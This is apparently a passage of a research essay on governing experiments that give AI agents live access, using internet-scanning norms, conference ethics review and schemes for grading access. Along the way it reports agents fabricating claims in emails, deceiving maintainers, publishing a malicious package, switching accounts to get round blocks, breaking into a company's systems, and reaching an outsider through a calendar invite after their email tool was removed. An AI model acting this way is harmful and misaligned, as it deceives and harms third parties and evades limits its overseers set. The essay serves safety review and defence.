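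To limit the burden on others, researchers should scan no more than the study needs and spread the traffic over time or over several source addresses. ZMap spreads its traffic by visiting addresses in a scrambled order, so a block of 256 neighbouring addresses receives one 40-byte packet about every ten seconds. It multiplies the number of the current address by a fixed number, divides the result by a prime slightly larger than the number of possible addresses, and takes the remainder as the next address. With a suitable multiplier, this reaches every address exactly once, so ZMap doesn't need to record which addresses it has already scanned.

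For its regular surveys, the team spread each scan over 12 hours and 64 source addresses to set off fewer alarms. It acknowledged that this was a difficult balance, because it did not want to hide the scans from administrators who would want to know about them.

### Complaints and exclusions

The team ran about 200 scans in a year and received replies from 145 recipients. Most either warned that the team's machines might be infected or politely asked to be left out. The team excluded the networks of 91 people or organisations, which contained 3,753,899 addresses, or 0.11 percent of the public total. Two internet providers accounted for about half of these addresses. Fifteen replies were hostile, with threats of legal action or a flood of traffic to disable the university's network. Such a flood arrived in two cases, and the university's internet provider blocked it. In a later talk listed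 on InfoconDB, a team member recalled that someone had mistaken a scan for an Iranian attack on American banks, and that the FBI had visited.

The small number of complaints is weak evidence that the scans did little harm. In interviews with Amin and colleagues, one researcher described operators who restart a crashed mail server without learning that a scan had crashed it. Another had overwhelmed a misconfigured router, so that nobody could connect to it. Operators can opt out only of scans they notice and can trace.

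### Attribution and compliance

In November 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published a common method for tracing probes to their source. *Attribution of Internet Probes* (RFC 9511; Vyncke, 2023) suggests that researchers put a short file named probing.txt at a standard place on the scanning machine's website, with a contact address, a one-line description of the measurements and an expiry date. Researchers can also put a link to the file in the probe itself, which helps when the machine cannot run a website. However, some networks may discard the altered packet, which would distort the results.

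RFC 9511 is advice, not a standard, and recipients cannot be sure that a probe's label is true. An attacker could label a probe with a university's contact details, and the university would then get the angry emails and calls. Recipients who cannot confirm a label should treat the probe as if it had none.

Many scanners do not follow guidelines on identification and opt-out. *Profiling Internet Scanners* (Mazel, Fontugne and Fukuda, 2017) examined 15 years of traffic on a Japanese backbone link and identified 18 scanning entities, such as universities and security companies. Only seven (39 percent) fully followed the ZMap guidelines. *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* (Kasama, Endo and colleagues, 2025) identified 46 scanning organisations. Nearly 70 percent of the scanners that seemed to be conducting surveys did not reveal their identity, and about half of those that could be identified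 offered no effective way to opt out.

Only seven scanners in that study checked that an opt-out request came from a legitimate administrator. The check matters because one request can remove many addresses from a study. *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!* (2020) reports that nine requests removed 29,360,925 addresses from its scan, nearly eight times as many as the 91 exclusions at Michigan removed. Microsoft, which scans for its security products, asks for information to help verify who owns the addresses.

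Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues revised the original practices in *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024). They now let opt-outs expire after one to two years because addresses change hands, and most owners do not ask again. They encourage researchers to check whether existing data would suffice before scanning, and warn that following the practices does not by itself make a study ethical.

In effect, though, these practices often replace a review. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a scan of websites' encryption that used reverse DNS, a project page and an opt-out. The institution's ethics board confirmed that the scan needed no approval because it collected no personally identifiable information. Similar reasoning had exempted Encore.

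### Rules for an agent that contacts strangers

Some researchers have already applied these rules to email. For *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), a team scanned for vulnerable websites and wrote to the operators. Each message mentioned the study and gave contact details for opting out. The team's institution did not require ethics approval. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) cautions that such studies may conflict with ethical and legal obligations, for instance when they are covert and involve deception.

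These researchers knew what they were sending and had something useful to tell the recipients. People who run AI agents often have neither advantage, so they need stricter versions of the scanning rules.

| Scanning practice | Rule for an agent |
|---|---|
| Coordinate with local network staff | Tell the institution's help desk, the model's developer and the email provider before the first message |
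| Identify the source | Name the responsible organisation in every message |
| Give a contact address | Provide a mailbox that a person reads every day while the agent is running |
| Explain the purpose | Link to a page that describes the study, the agent's access, the records it keeps and the end date |
| Honour opt-outs | Check every recipient against a do-not-contact list shared with other projects |
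| Scan no more than needed | Limit messages per person, per organisation and in total |

The first rule should include the model's developer because strangers may complain to the developer. For example, some people blamed Anthropic for AI Village's email to Rob Pike.

A contact address is useful only if somebody answers. One of Amin and colleagues' interviewees usually replies to complaints within 24 hours. Another learned not to start scans at the weekend, because people do not answer then if something breaks. A third watches for complaints even over Christmas, which is when AI Village's agents wrote to Pike.

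The limit on messages should depend on what the researchers want to learn. Most of the Village's agents began inventing claims after five to ten emails, so four agents with a limit of 20 each would probably have shown the same pattern in 80 emails instead of about 300. A limit per organisation would also help, since two people at Heifer International each had to decline the same tool.

### Proposals for agents to identify themselves to websites

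RFC 9511 relies on the sender's honesty, but newer proposals use cryptography. The best developed is Web Bot Auth, whose first drafts Meunier (2025) announced in May 2025. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a version in which the sender proves its identity in four steps:

1. The operator creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
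3. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and indicates where to find the public one.
4. The website that receives the request fetches the public key and checks the signature.

An impostor could still copy the operator's name but could not produce a valid signature without the private key. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted the draft as a candidate standard on 1 September 2026, according to *terms.txt* (2026).

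Other proposals cover the agent's purpose. The draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (May 2026) describes a file in which an operator states the agent's identity, its purpose and its expected request rate. This is close to what RFC 9511 recommends for scanners. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that each request identify the user the agent represents and state what the agent intends to do.

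Website owners may also get better ways to refuse. Another IETF group is standardising a vocabulary for stating, partly through robots.txt, how automated systems may use a site's content. *terms.txt* goes further and proposes a protocol that lets a site set terms for each part of the site and each purpose. An owner could then refuse before an agent acts, which recipients of the ZMap team's scans could not do. But these proposals cover websites, and a person with a public email address has no comparable way to tell agents to stay away.

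All of these schemes are voluntary for operators, and *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that some browsing agents do not identify themselves. A signature also shows who is responsible for a request but not what sent it, because an ordinary script can use an agent's credentials, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whom to complain to. A bigger problem is that the signature goes to the website's server. If an agent fills in a charity's contact form, the employee who reads the message may never learn that the request was signed, so the message itself still has to name the operator.

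Identification may also change what an experiment measures. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) predicts a web that admits identified, trusted agents and restricts anonymous ones. Researchers would then have a reason to identify their agents, but they would learn less about what an anonymous attacker's agent could do. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues accept that some scans are better done without attribution. Researchers who need the same exception for an agent experiment should have to justify it to someone outside their team.

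### Where the comparison with scanning fails

Unlike a probe, which occupies a machine for microseconds, an email takes a person's attention. If each recipient spends half a minute reading and deleting a message, 10,000 messages take about 83 hours of people's time. People also mind emails more. The Michigan team received fewer than one reply per scan, though each scan covered more than three billion addresses, whereas at least three programmers objected to the Village's emails, which numbered in the hundreds.

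A researcher can ask 300 charities for permission first, though nobody could ask the owners of three billion addresses. The request would itself be an unsolicited email, which is a difficulty, but a person could write it once, keep it short and treat silence as a refusal. The charities would then get one honest question instead of a sales campaign that nobody had checked.

Opting out is a poor substitute for consent because it comes after the first intrusion, so its value depends on how many later ones it prevents. An operator who opted out after the first of Michigan's 200 scans avoided nearly all of them. A charity that an agent emails once gains nothing by opting out of that study, and would benefit only if projects shared an opt-out list.

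Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues doubt that institutions should share lists of excluded networks, because the addresses change owners. Personal email addresses rarely change owners, so a shared list of them would go out of date more slowly. Opt-out requests would also be easier to verify, because a request sent from a mailbox is fair evidence that the owner made it. However, a published list of working addresses would attract spammers. A service that only let researchers check whether a particular address was on the list would expose much less.

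Blocking is also less effective against agents than against scanners. Georgia Tech's *Opt-Out Page* lists the addresses its scans come from, so a network operator can block them all without asking anyone. An agent with a browser can switch to a new account, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's July test. The rules for agents therefore work only if researchers close off all other routes and send every outgoing message through a system that checks the do-not-contact list and adds the name of the agent's operator.

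Administrators who notice a scan may fear an attack, and one of Amin and colleagues' interviewees found that explaining the study and stopping at once settles the matter. Even perfect identification would not have solved Pike's problem, since disclosure did not make the Village's email any more welcome to him.

Many scanners ignore identification and opt-out rules, so someone should test an agent's procedures for both before the experiment starts. A reviewer could write to the contact address and time the reply, then opt out and have the researchers instruct the agent to email the reviewer by any means it can find, to see whether the opt-out stops it.

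## Conference ethics review of agent experiments

The practices that scanners follow are voluntary, but a conference can enforce its rules by refusing to publish a paper. Computer scientists present much of their work at conferences, where a program committee of researchers from the same field reviews each submission. Committee members are often the first people outside a project to consider its ethics, because companies and non-profits may have no review board and a university board may decline to review the project, as Encore's creators found. Kangjie Lu's group, which sent flawed patches to Linux, contacted its university's board only after conference reviewers advised it to, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*. By then the Linux maintainers had spent time on the patches.

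### Changes after the Linux patch study

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), one of the four leading computer security conferences, accepted the Linux paper. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, traces what the four did next, using 99 calls for papers, which set out conferences' submission rules, and interviews with 20 security researchers. In 2022, the year after the controversy, IEEE S&P and the USENIX Security Symposium began setting up research ethics committees. IEEE S&P also started referring authors to *The Menlo Report*, a decade after its publication.

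Nine of the interviewees mentioned the Linux paper as a cause. One senior researcher thought it had only sped up a change already under way. Submissions had also more than doubled since 2020, which contributed to the change. When the conferences were small, a whole program committee could meet in one room to discuss every paper and raise any ethical concerns.

Reviewers now flag papers for a conference's ethics committee by ticking a box on the review form. One or two committee members read each flagged paper, question the authors through the submission website, and make a recommendation to the program chairs, who decide. In 2025 USENIX added philosophers to its committee and paired them with technical members.

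### Four conferences' rules in 2026

The table compares two security conferences with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the Internet Measurement Conference (IMC), which rejected an early version of the Encore paper. The two security conferences published their 2027 calls for papers in 2026.

| Conference | What authors provide | Who raises concerns | Who decides | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
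| ACM IMC 2026 | Compulsory "Ethics" appendix, which can be one sentence | Authors or the program committee | Program committee | Accept, sometimes after a shepherd approves changes, or reject |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Recommended ethics appendix | Reviewers, who assess every paper's ethics | Chairs and program committee | Accept, accept once a shepherd approves changes, or reject |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Compulsory ethics field on the submission form | Reviewers | Program chairs, advised by the ethics committee | Accept or reject |
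| NeurIPS (2026) | Checklist based on a code of ethics | Mainly the program committee | Program committee, advised by ethics reviewers | Accept, often with suggested changes, or in rare cases reject |

IEEE S&P has shepherds, committee members who check that authors have made the changes reviewers wanted, but it has no conditional acceptance. It therefore cannot accept a paper on condition that the authors notify everyone their agent contacted. It can ask about notification before the decision, and it publishes any remaining concerns in a short review attached to the paper. Authors must wait a year to resubmit a rejected paper.

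ACM IMC has the firmest rule on timing. If a study involves human subjects, the authors' review board must approve it before it takes place, and the authors must submit the form they gave the board. The program committee can still judge the ethics for itself.

Hantke and colleagues report that in 2025 USENIX became the first of the four security conferences to require an ethics section in every paper, and that it rejected more than 20 percent of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. For 2026, USENIX also made authors attest that they had read its ethics guidelines and believed their research was ethical. For 2027, it made the ethics appendix optional. ACM CCS, another of the four, had by then adopted USENIX's 2026 policy.

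### Whether the rules cover agents and strangers

None of the four conferences appears to mention AI agents in its ethics rules. The closest rule is IEEE S&P's, which covers experiments that interact with "live systems that do not belong to the authors". Authors must discuss in detail how they limited harm. Harm can include wasting the time of employees at the organisation that hosts the system, and upsetting or confusing the system's owners, operators or users.

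Under this rule, Kapoor and colleagues would have had to discuss the time that Apple's reviewers spent on their app. The maintainers whom Mythos 5 deceived in AISI's test would probably count as operators of a live system. The rule applies less clearly to Rob Pike, because AI Village's organisers could say that they were not studying any system he owned or used. It applies even less clearly to a charity whose name an agent misuses.

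IEEE S&P also requires authors who use or study generative AI to disclose and justify it in a separate field. Reviewers would learn from this field that a project involved a model, but not necessarily what the model could access. The field could easily include a question about live access.

The NeurIPS code of ethics covers direct interactions "between a technical system and human participants" as well as those between researchers and participants. An agent's message would therefore count even though no researcher wrote it. Whether it counts under the Common Rule is unclear. But authors could argue that a stranger who receives an unwanted email is not a participant under the NeurIPS code.

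Other conferences have broader rules that could cover almost anyone an experiment affects. IMC's committee may object to a study that has no human subjects, and it asks authors to consider indirect effects. The 2025 USENIX guidelines encourage authors to think about every stakeholder, "not just the most obvious" one. Reviewers could apply either rule to an agent experiment, but authors who think they are studying only their agent may not realise that the rules concern them. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that the papers with the worst ethical problems come from authors who do not see that ethics applies to their work.

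### How often a flag changes the outcome

The most detailed figures come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers (2.9 percent). The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight met the conditions. They rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. A separate track for datasets rejected another, partly on ethical grounds.

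NeurIPS later reported 474 flagged papers in 2022 (4.4 percent) and 502 in 2023 (3.8 percent). The main track had grown to 21,575 submissions by 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), which gives no ethics figures. At the main track's 2023 flagging rate, ethics reviewers would have had about 690 papers to read.

Whether a paper gets flagged for ethics review depends heavily on who reads it. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees as an experiment. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Ethics reviewers also disagreed on about a quarter of the papers that two of them read, with one seeing an ethical issue and the other not.

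Some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them. NeurIPS (2022) found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of 419 flagged main-track papers, although a later post gives the number flagged as 362. In both years the organisers also found papers that reviewers should have flagged, by searching the submissions for terms such as "facial recognition". A similar search for experiments in which an agent sent email or used real websites would select papers by what the agent could do, even if the experiment had seemed harmless to reviewers.

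Comparable figures for security conferences are scarce. The rejections at USENIX in 2025 were mostly for a missing section, so they are little evidence of how the researchers behaved. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. Authors who discussed ethics mostly reported board approval, the protection of human subjects and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. They seldom considered whether an experiment's benefits outweighed its harms, which is the main question when an agent takes up strangers' time.

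### What program committees can do that boards cannot

Program committees have the technical knowledge that IRBs often lack, as several of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. A security researcher who reads that an agent had a browser will probably see that the agent could have opened its own email account.

Conference rules also apply to authors who have no ethics review board. A company that submits a paper to IEEE S&P must fill in the same ethics field as a university. IMC expects authors without a review board to explain how their study met ethical principles, and NeurIPS accepts an informal review by colleagues if there is no formal process.

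Conference reviewers are also more independent than most of the people who have so far approved agents' access. IEEE S&P does not let committee members handle papers by their close collaborators and hides authors' names from reviewers, whereas AI Village's organisers decide which of their own agents' messages to send.

Reviewers depend on what authors tell them, but a team may not know everything its agent did. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, overlooked the invented phone number during their run. USENIX partly addresses this problem by requiring authors to share the data and code needed to check their main results or explain why they cannot. For an open-world evaluation, the shared data would probably include the agent's logs, which reviewers could search for messages to strangers. The authors would first have to remove the strangers' personal details from the logs.

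### After the harm, and only for those who submit

Most of an agent's effects on outsiders are over by the time its operators write a paper. Rejecting the paper cannot recover the time Apple's reviewers spent, and it may even lead to more harm because, as Hantke and colleagues point out, others may run the same experiment without knowing that someone has already done it. Publishing the paper with a warning, as SIGCOMM did with Encore, avoids this but may suggest that interesting results excuse bad methods. The warning is also easy to miss, because authors often post their own copy of the paper without it.

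Authors rejected by one conference can submit to another. One interviewee had seen a leading security conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds. Half of the 20 interviewees complained that guidelines change from year to year even at a single conference.

Other researchers learn little from conferences' ethics decisions. ACM IMC keeps rejected papers permanently confidential. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and it lets accepted authors decide whether to publish the ethics review. IEEE S&P publishes its committee's concerns only for papers it accepts. A team that wants to know how many unsolicited emails a committee would tolerate therefore has almost no earlier decisions to consult. Hantke and colleagues recommend publishing anonymised accounts of rejections. One senior interviewee was wary of putting ethics discussions in writing, because a written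 record can reveal, for instance, that researchers knowingly broke a minor law.

The biggest gap is that conferences have no say over people who do not submit papers to them. AI Village's organisers publish their findings on their own website. Anthropic described its office shop in company posts, and the public learned about Andon Market mostly from journalists. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI published their own reports on the agents that attacked real systems in 2026. None of these accounts had to pass a conference's ethics review before publication. Their publishers could later submit papers based on them, but a company or a government institute needs a conference's approval less than a doctoral student does.

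The Zurich researchers decided not to publish their Reddit experiment after the public outcry, so no conference or journal had to judge it. Kapoor et al. and Shapira et al. wrote papers that a conference could assess, but by then they had already run the agents, using safeguards they chose themselves.

### Bringing the review forward

Defenders of conference review can reply that researchers plan with publication in mind, so a rule enforced after an experiment can still affect its design. Some evidence supports this. One interviewee had thought more about ethics for USENIX's 2025 conference than for any other and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers. *The Menlo Report*'s broad view of who has a stake in a study has also spread through conference rules. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) was written to help authors meet USENIX's stakeholder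 analysis requirement, which applied to all submissions in 2026.

The effect is weaker when authors treat the requirement as paperwork. Two junior interviewees admitted to copying the ethics section from other papers or having a language model write it. Authors also cannot design an experiment to meet a rule they have not read, and a team may choose a conference only after its agent has finished running.

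Early consultation would help more, but conferences have struggled to provide it. Senior interviewees recalled a service that answered researchers' ethical questions before submission. The organisers dropped it because few people used it and the authors who most needed advice were often the least likely to ask. Three junior interviewees wanted such a service, but at least four senior ones thought committees did not have the time. IEEE S&P's chairs still offer to discuss how the ethics policy applies to a submission, but that would be too late for most agent experiments.

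Hantke and colleagues mention two proposals for formal review at the design stage. Researchers could register their plans before starting, as medical researchers do, or several institutions could share review boards. The plan for an agent experiment would have to specify the agent's access and the limits on its messages. Hantke and colleagues also suggest that security conferences set up a joint body to coordinate policies and advise on difficult projects while researchers are still designing them.

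Conferences could also combine IMC's requirement for proof of prior approval with NeurIPS's acceptance of informal reviews. Any paper about an agent with live access would then have to include a review dated before the experiment, by a board or, if the board declines, by qualified people outside the team. Reviewers could check the date and compare the approved access with the logs. Encore could have met this requirement without an IRB. AI Village's organisers could still ignore it.

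## Grading access by reversibility, reach and effects on third parties

If conferences or funders required prior review of every experiment that gives an agent live access, an agent that only reads web pages would go through the same process as one that can publish software. Reviewers could match their effort to the danger by grading the access first. The most important questions for outsiders are whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, how many people or systems those actions can affect, and whether the people affected agreed to take part.

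### Reversibility, reach and consent

To grade reversibility, reviewers have to know who can undo an action, how completely, and with how much effort or money. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). An action is R1, or fully restorable, if there is a complete record of the earlier state, that state can be restored without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An R2 action leaves a difference that a further step, such as a refund, can make up for with limited effort or money. Recovery from an R3 action depends on another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. An email to a stranger is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because the stranger may already have read it.

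By these definitions, Anthropic could not have promised to undo Mythos 5's malicious package, because outside systems ran it before PyPI removed it.

Undoing an action can do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed it further. Restoring the whole file to its original state erased the other person's work every time. A researcher who deletes an agent's public document after an experiment could similarly erase strangers' additions.

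Reversibility is different from severity. Sending a thank-you email is irreversible but trivial, while locking a hospital out of its records for an hour is reversible but grave. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, therefore grades the two separately. It also distinguishes restoring data from undoing the consequences. For example, deleting a false review restores the web page but does not bring back customers who read it and went elsewhere.

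Reach is the number of people or systems an action can affect. *AURA-Eval* counts only those the action affects directly, and separately grades how much others depend on them. A reviewer who counted only direct contacts would have put the reach of Mythos 5's package at one registry. Counting everyone who could plausibly receive, install or run what the agent produces makes more sense for experiments.

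Reviewers also need to know the reach of the whole experiment. An agent allowed to send one email per run could send 500 over 500 runs. If every run starts from the same short list of addresses, a few people would receive them all.

The third dimension is the effect on people who did not agree to take part. It separates AI Village from *Agents of Chaos*, where most of the people involved had volunteered. Consent covers only what people agreed to, so a volunteer who attacks an agent has not agreed to let it email their employer. An agent can also affect third parties it never contacts, as when AI Village's agents used Heifer International's name in emails to other charities.

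### What published schemes measure and omit

Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 grade agents or their individual actions, though mostly for companies and software developers. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, rates the worst thing an agent did under attack on a seven-level scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts the actions of financial firms' agents into twelve classes. Developers can label tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software.

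Other schemes cover a whole system. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores a company's own agents on twelve dimensions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists factors that make an agent riskier. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by how involved the user is. *EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026) proposes scoring an agent's ethical conduct from its logs.

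| Scheme | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Waghmare and Sufi | Who can undo an action, and how | Severity and the number of people affected |
| MCP tool labels | Whether a tool only reads, may destroy data or reaches outside systems | Who can undo its effects, and at what cost |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Reversibility, effects on other parties and gains in privilege | How many people the action affected |
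| *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* | Kinds of action an agent may take | Reach, since a notice to one customer and a public post share a class |
| Liu and colleagues | Autonomy, reach, reversibility and nine other dimensions | Differences between kinds of outsider |
| IMDA | Factors that affect the likelihood and impact of harm | A score that would decide the level of review |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | The user's role, from directing each step to only observing | What the agent can affect |
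| Pallikala and Hariprasad | Conduct, including honesty to third parties | The agent's access before it starts |

None of these schemes appears to grade access by whether the people affected consented. Consent may matter less to a company whose agents mostly serve its own staff and customers, but it is central to research ethics.

Autonomy is a poor substitute for reversibility, reach and effects on third parties. An agent that plays a game in a sandbox unsupervised for a week is highly autonomous but affects no one. IMDA treats autonomy as a factor in the likelihood of harm and reversibility as a factor in its severity. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some researchers also base autonomy levels on the agent's performance, others on the agent's role, and others on the user's role. A review form that asked only for an "autonomy level" would therefore get answers that reviewers could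 not compare.

Liu and colleagues put an agent in the high-risk tier if it gets a top score on any dimension, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious danger. This rule is too blunt for experiments, because access to third-party systems alone gets a top score. An agent that only reads public websites would share a tier with one that has open internet access and no safeguards.

Companies already use tiers to decide how closely to supervise agents. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests on its own, subject to later audits, and needs an engineer's approval for another 30 percent. It does not handle the remaining 10 percent, such as security changes. The drug company MSD sends its least independent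 agents through a light process and its most independent ones to a technical review.

Irreversible actions may be a small share of what agents do. *Anthropic Reveals How Autonomous AI Agents Really Are In The Wild*, a summary of the company's research, reports that only about 0.8 percent of the actions studied looked irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But at that rate, an experiment with 10,000 actions would include about 80 irreversible ones, and an agent whose task is to write to people would take far more.

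### Designs that lower a grade

Researchers can lower an experiment's access grade by limiting which actions the agent can complete. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. A person first worked through each task and identified the final request, the browser message that would place the order or submit the application. When an agent attempted the task, software monitored its network traffic, copied that request and blocked it before it reached the website. A judging model then compared the agent's work with the person's.

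The block greatly reduced the experiment's reach. The eight models made 1,224 attempts and passed about 215. Without the block, companies could have received roughly 200 convincing but unwanted orders, bookings and applications, as well as some botched ones.

Zhang and colleagues call this a "task-scoped safety envelope", because it covers only the request they identified for each task. Page loads, logins and searches still go through. The researchers therefore left out tasks with several irreversible steps, uncontrolled changes to account settings, or payments that they could not safely intercept. The software blocked the right request in every human run, but an agent could send a request nobody had identified, such as asking for a booking through a live chat. A website might also hold an appointment slot while the agent fills in the form.

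The block also limits what researchers can learn, because no outsider ever responds to the request. Where a study needs that response, researchers have to lower the grade in other ways:

- **Spending caps** limit how much an agent can lose. A $100 cap still allows a hundred $1 orders from different sellers, so researchers should also limit the number of purchases.
- **Approved recipients** fix the reach beforehand. If everyone on the list has agreed to take part, the list also removes most effects on third parties, as long as the agent has no other way to contact people.
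- **Human approval before sending** can stop a bad message, but people who approve many requests start to trust them too readily. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and monitoring how often reviewers refuse and how quickly they respond.
- **Dry runs**, which Kapoor and colleagues stopped just before submission, reveal mistakes early. They do not lower the grade of the full run unless the researchers change the setup as a result.

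IMDA advises companies to prefer limits that block a tool outright over instructions in a prompt. A mail server that rejects every address not on an approved list should therefore lower the access grade, but a prompt telling the agent to use only those addresses should not.

### Five setups and the review each would get

A simple scheme could score each dimension from 0 to 2. For reversibility, 0 means there is nothing to undo, 1 means the researchers can undo or make up for the effects at a known cost, and 2 means they cannot. For reach, 0 means no more traffic than an ordinary website visitor creates, 1 means more than that, up to a limit the researchers enforce, and 2 means there is no enforced limit. For third parties, 0 means only people who consented could notice any effect, 1 means others might face ordinary inconvenience, and 2 means others might suffer something worse, such as deception,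 a break-in or lost data.

| Setup | Reversibility | Reach | Third parties | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only browsing without logins or forms, at a limited speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | A short written record |
| Up to ten purchases, worth $200 in total, from shops that accept returns | 1 | 1 | 1 | One qualified person outside the team |
| Publishing code on a public registry | 2 | 2 | 2 | A full committee |
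| One email each to 20 recipients the researchers chose | 2 | 1 | 1, or 0 if they agreed | One qualified person outside the team |
| Open internet access with the model's safeguards off | 2 | 2 | 2 | A full committee with a security specialist, after a test of the containment |

In this scheme, a project that scores 2 for reach or third parties goes to a full committee. A 2 for reversibility alone doesn't require this. If it did, a single email would need a committee meeting. That score affects the choice of safeguards. The researchers could check the purchases at the end of each day and return any mistakes, but they would have to check the emails before the agent sent them.

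The team that wants to publish code could avoid full committee review by using a private registry whose users have all volunteered. This would lower its reach score to 1 and its score for effects on third parties to 0. The team could still learn whether the agent writes safe packages, but it would learn much less about whether strangers would install them.

A committee would treat the two highest-scoring setups differently. It could inspect each package before publication, but it could not list everything an agent might do with open internet access. It would probably ask whether the agent needs that access at all, as AISI now does for its own tests.

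Reviewers will not always agree on the scores. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools in a registry, then one of them reviewed a sample with help from an AI system. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were higher. Some differences came from whether a rater counted an automatic notification to an outsider as an effect of the action. A committee could reduce disagreements by publishing graded examples, but researchers would still have some room to argue for a lower score.

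### Estimating how many third parties an experiment might reach

Reviewers could estimate the unplanned part of an experiment's reach by multiplying three numbers:

third parties reached = runs × share of runs with an out-of-scope action × third parties reached per such run

The table estimates how many outsiders 200 planned runs would reach, using rates from AISI's July test and from Anthropic's first search of its own tests. It shows the totals if each out-of-scope run reaches one outsider and if each reaches 15, the number of systems that ran Mythos 5's package.

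| Source of the rate | Share of runs | Expected out-of-scope runs in 200 | Reached at 1 per run | Reached at 15 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (20.9%) | 42 | 42 | 628 |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 (8.2%) | 16 | 16 | 246 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 6 | 6 | 86 |
| Anthropic, all runs searched | 6 of 141,006 (0.004%) | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.13 |

The estimates range from almost nobody to more than 600 people or systems, so they cannot serve as a forecast. The rates come from very different tests, and AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

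What counts as a run varies. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, giving the agent far more chances to go out of scope than a ten-minute task would.

The model matters as well. Apart from Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models in AISI's test took no out-of-scope actions in 44 runs, but that is weak evidence that they never would. Even if such actions occurred in 6.6 percent of runs, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 44 independent runs (0.934⁴⁴).

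The number of people reached per run is the hardest to estimate, because a few runs account for most of the effects. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. That run reached either one outsider or 9,000, depending on whether being scanned counts as being reached. In another incident, four runs attacked the same company, so multiplying the number of runs by the number reached per run would count that company four times. Runs can also influence one another, as some of AISI's did.

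The formula also leaves out contact that the researchers planned. AI Village's agents sent about 300 emails while doing roughly what the organisers had asked. A team's agents could still contact hundreds of people even if the team expects no out-of-scope actions.

The formula is more useful for setting a maximum. If the mail server accepts only 20 addresses and the agent has no other way to contact people, the experiment can reach at most 20 people, regardless of what the model does or how many runs there are. Without such a limit, the team has to defend its guesses about what share of runs will contact people and how many people each of those runs will reach. A reviewer who doubts either guess can ask for the limit.

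### Permissions that combine badly

An agent's tools can each look harmless and still do damage together. An agent that can read a participant's files and open web pages could send private details to whoever runs a site by putting them in the web address. For that agent, read-only browsing would deserve a 2 for reversibility, because nobody can take back a disclosure.

Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that, once an agent has read data, treats any action that could send data out as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of agents under attack, including 29 in which they could link the attacker's success to a particular action. The guard would have required human approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing. It would have added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The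 guard caught the 11 actions that the simpler rule missed because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which shows how much the grade of a "read-only" tool can depend on what else the agent can do.

Removing a risky tool may not remove the risk. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence took away an agent's email tool, and the standard measure showed that attacks had stopped working. But in one run the agent reached the attacker's address by inviting it to a calendar event. A reviewer who had crossed out "email" on a list of tools would have missed this, so reviewers should ask whether the agent can get a message to an outsider by any route.

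Several agents together can also do things that none could do alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends testing the whole system for such combined abilities. If one agent can read private files, another can post online, and the two can communicate, reviewers should grade them as a single agent with both abilities.

### Code execution with a network connection

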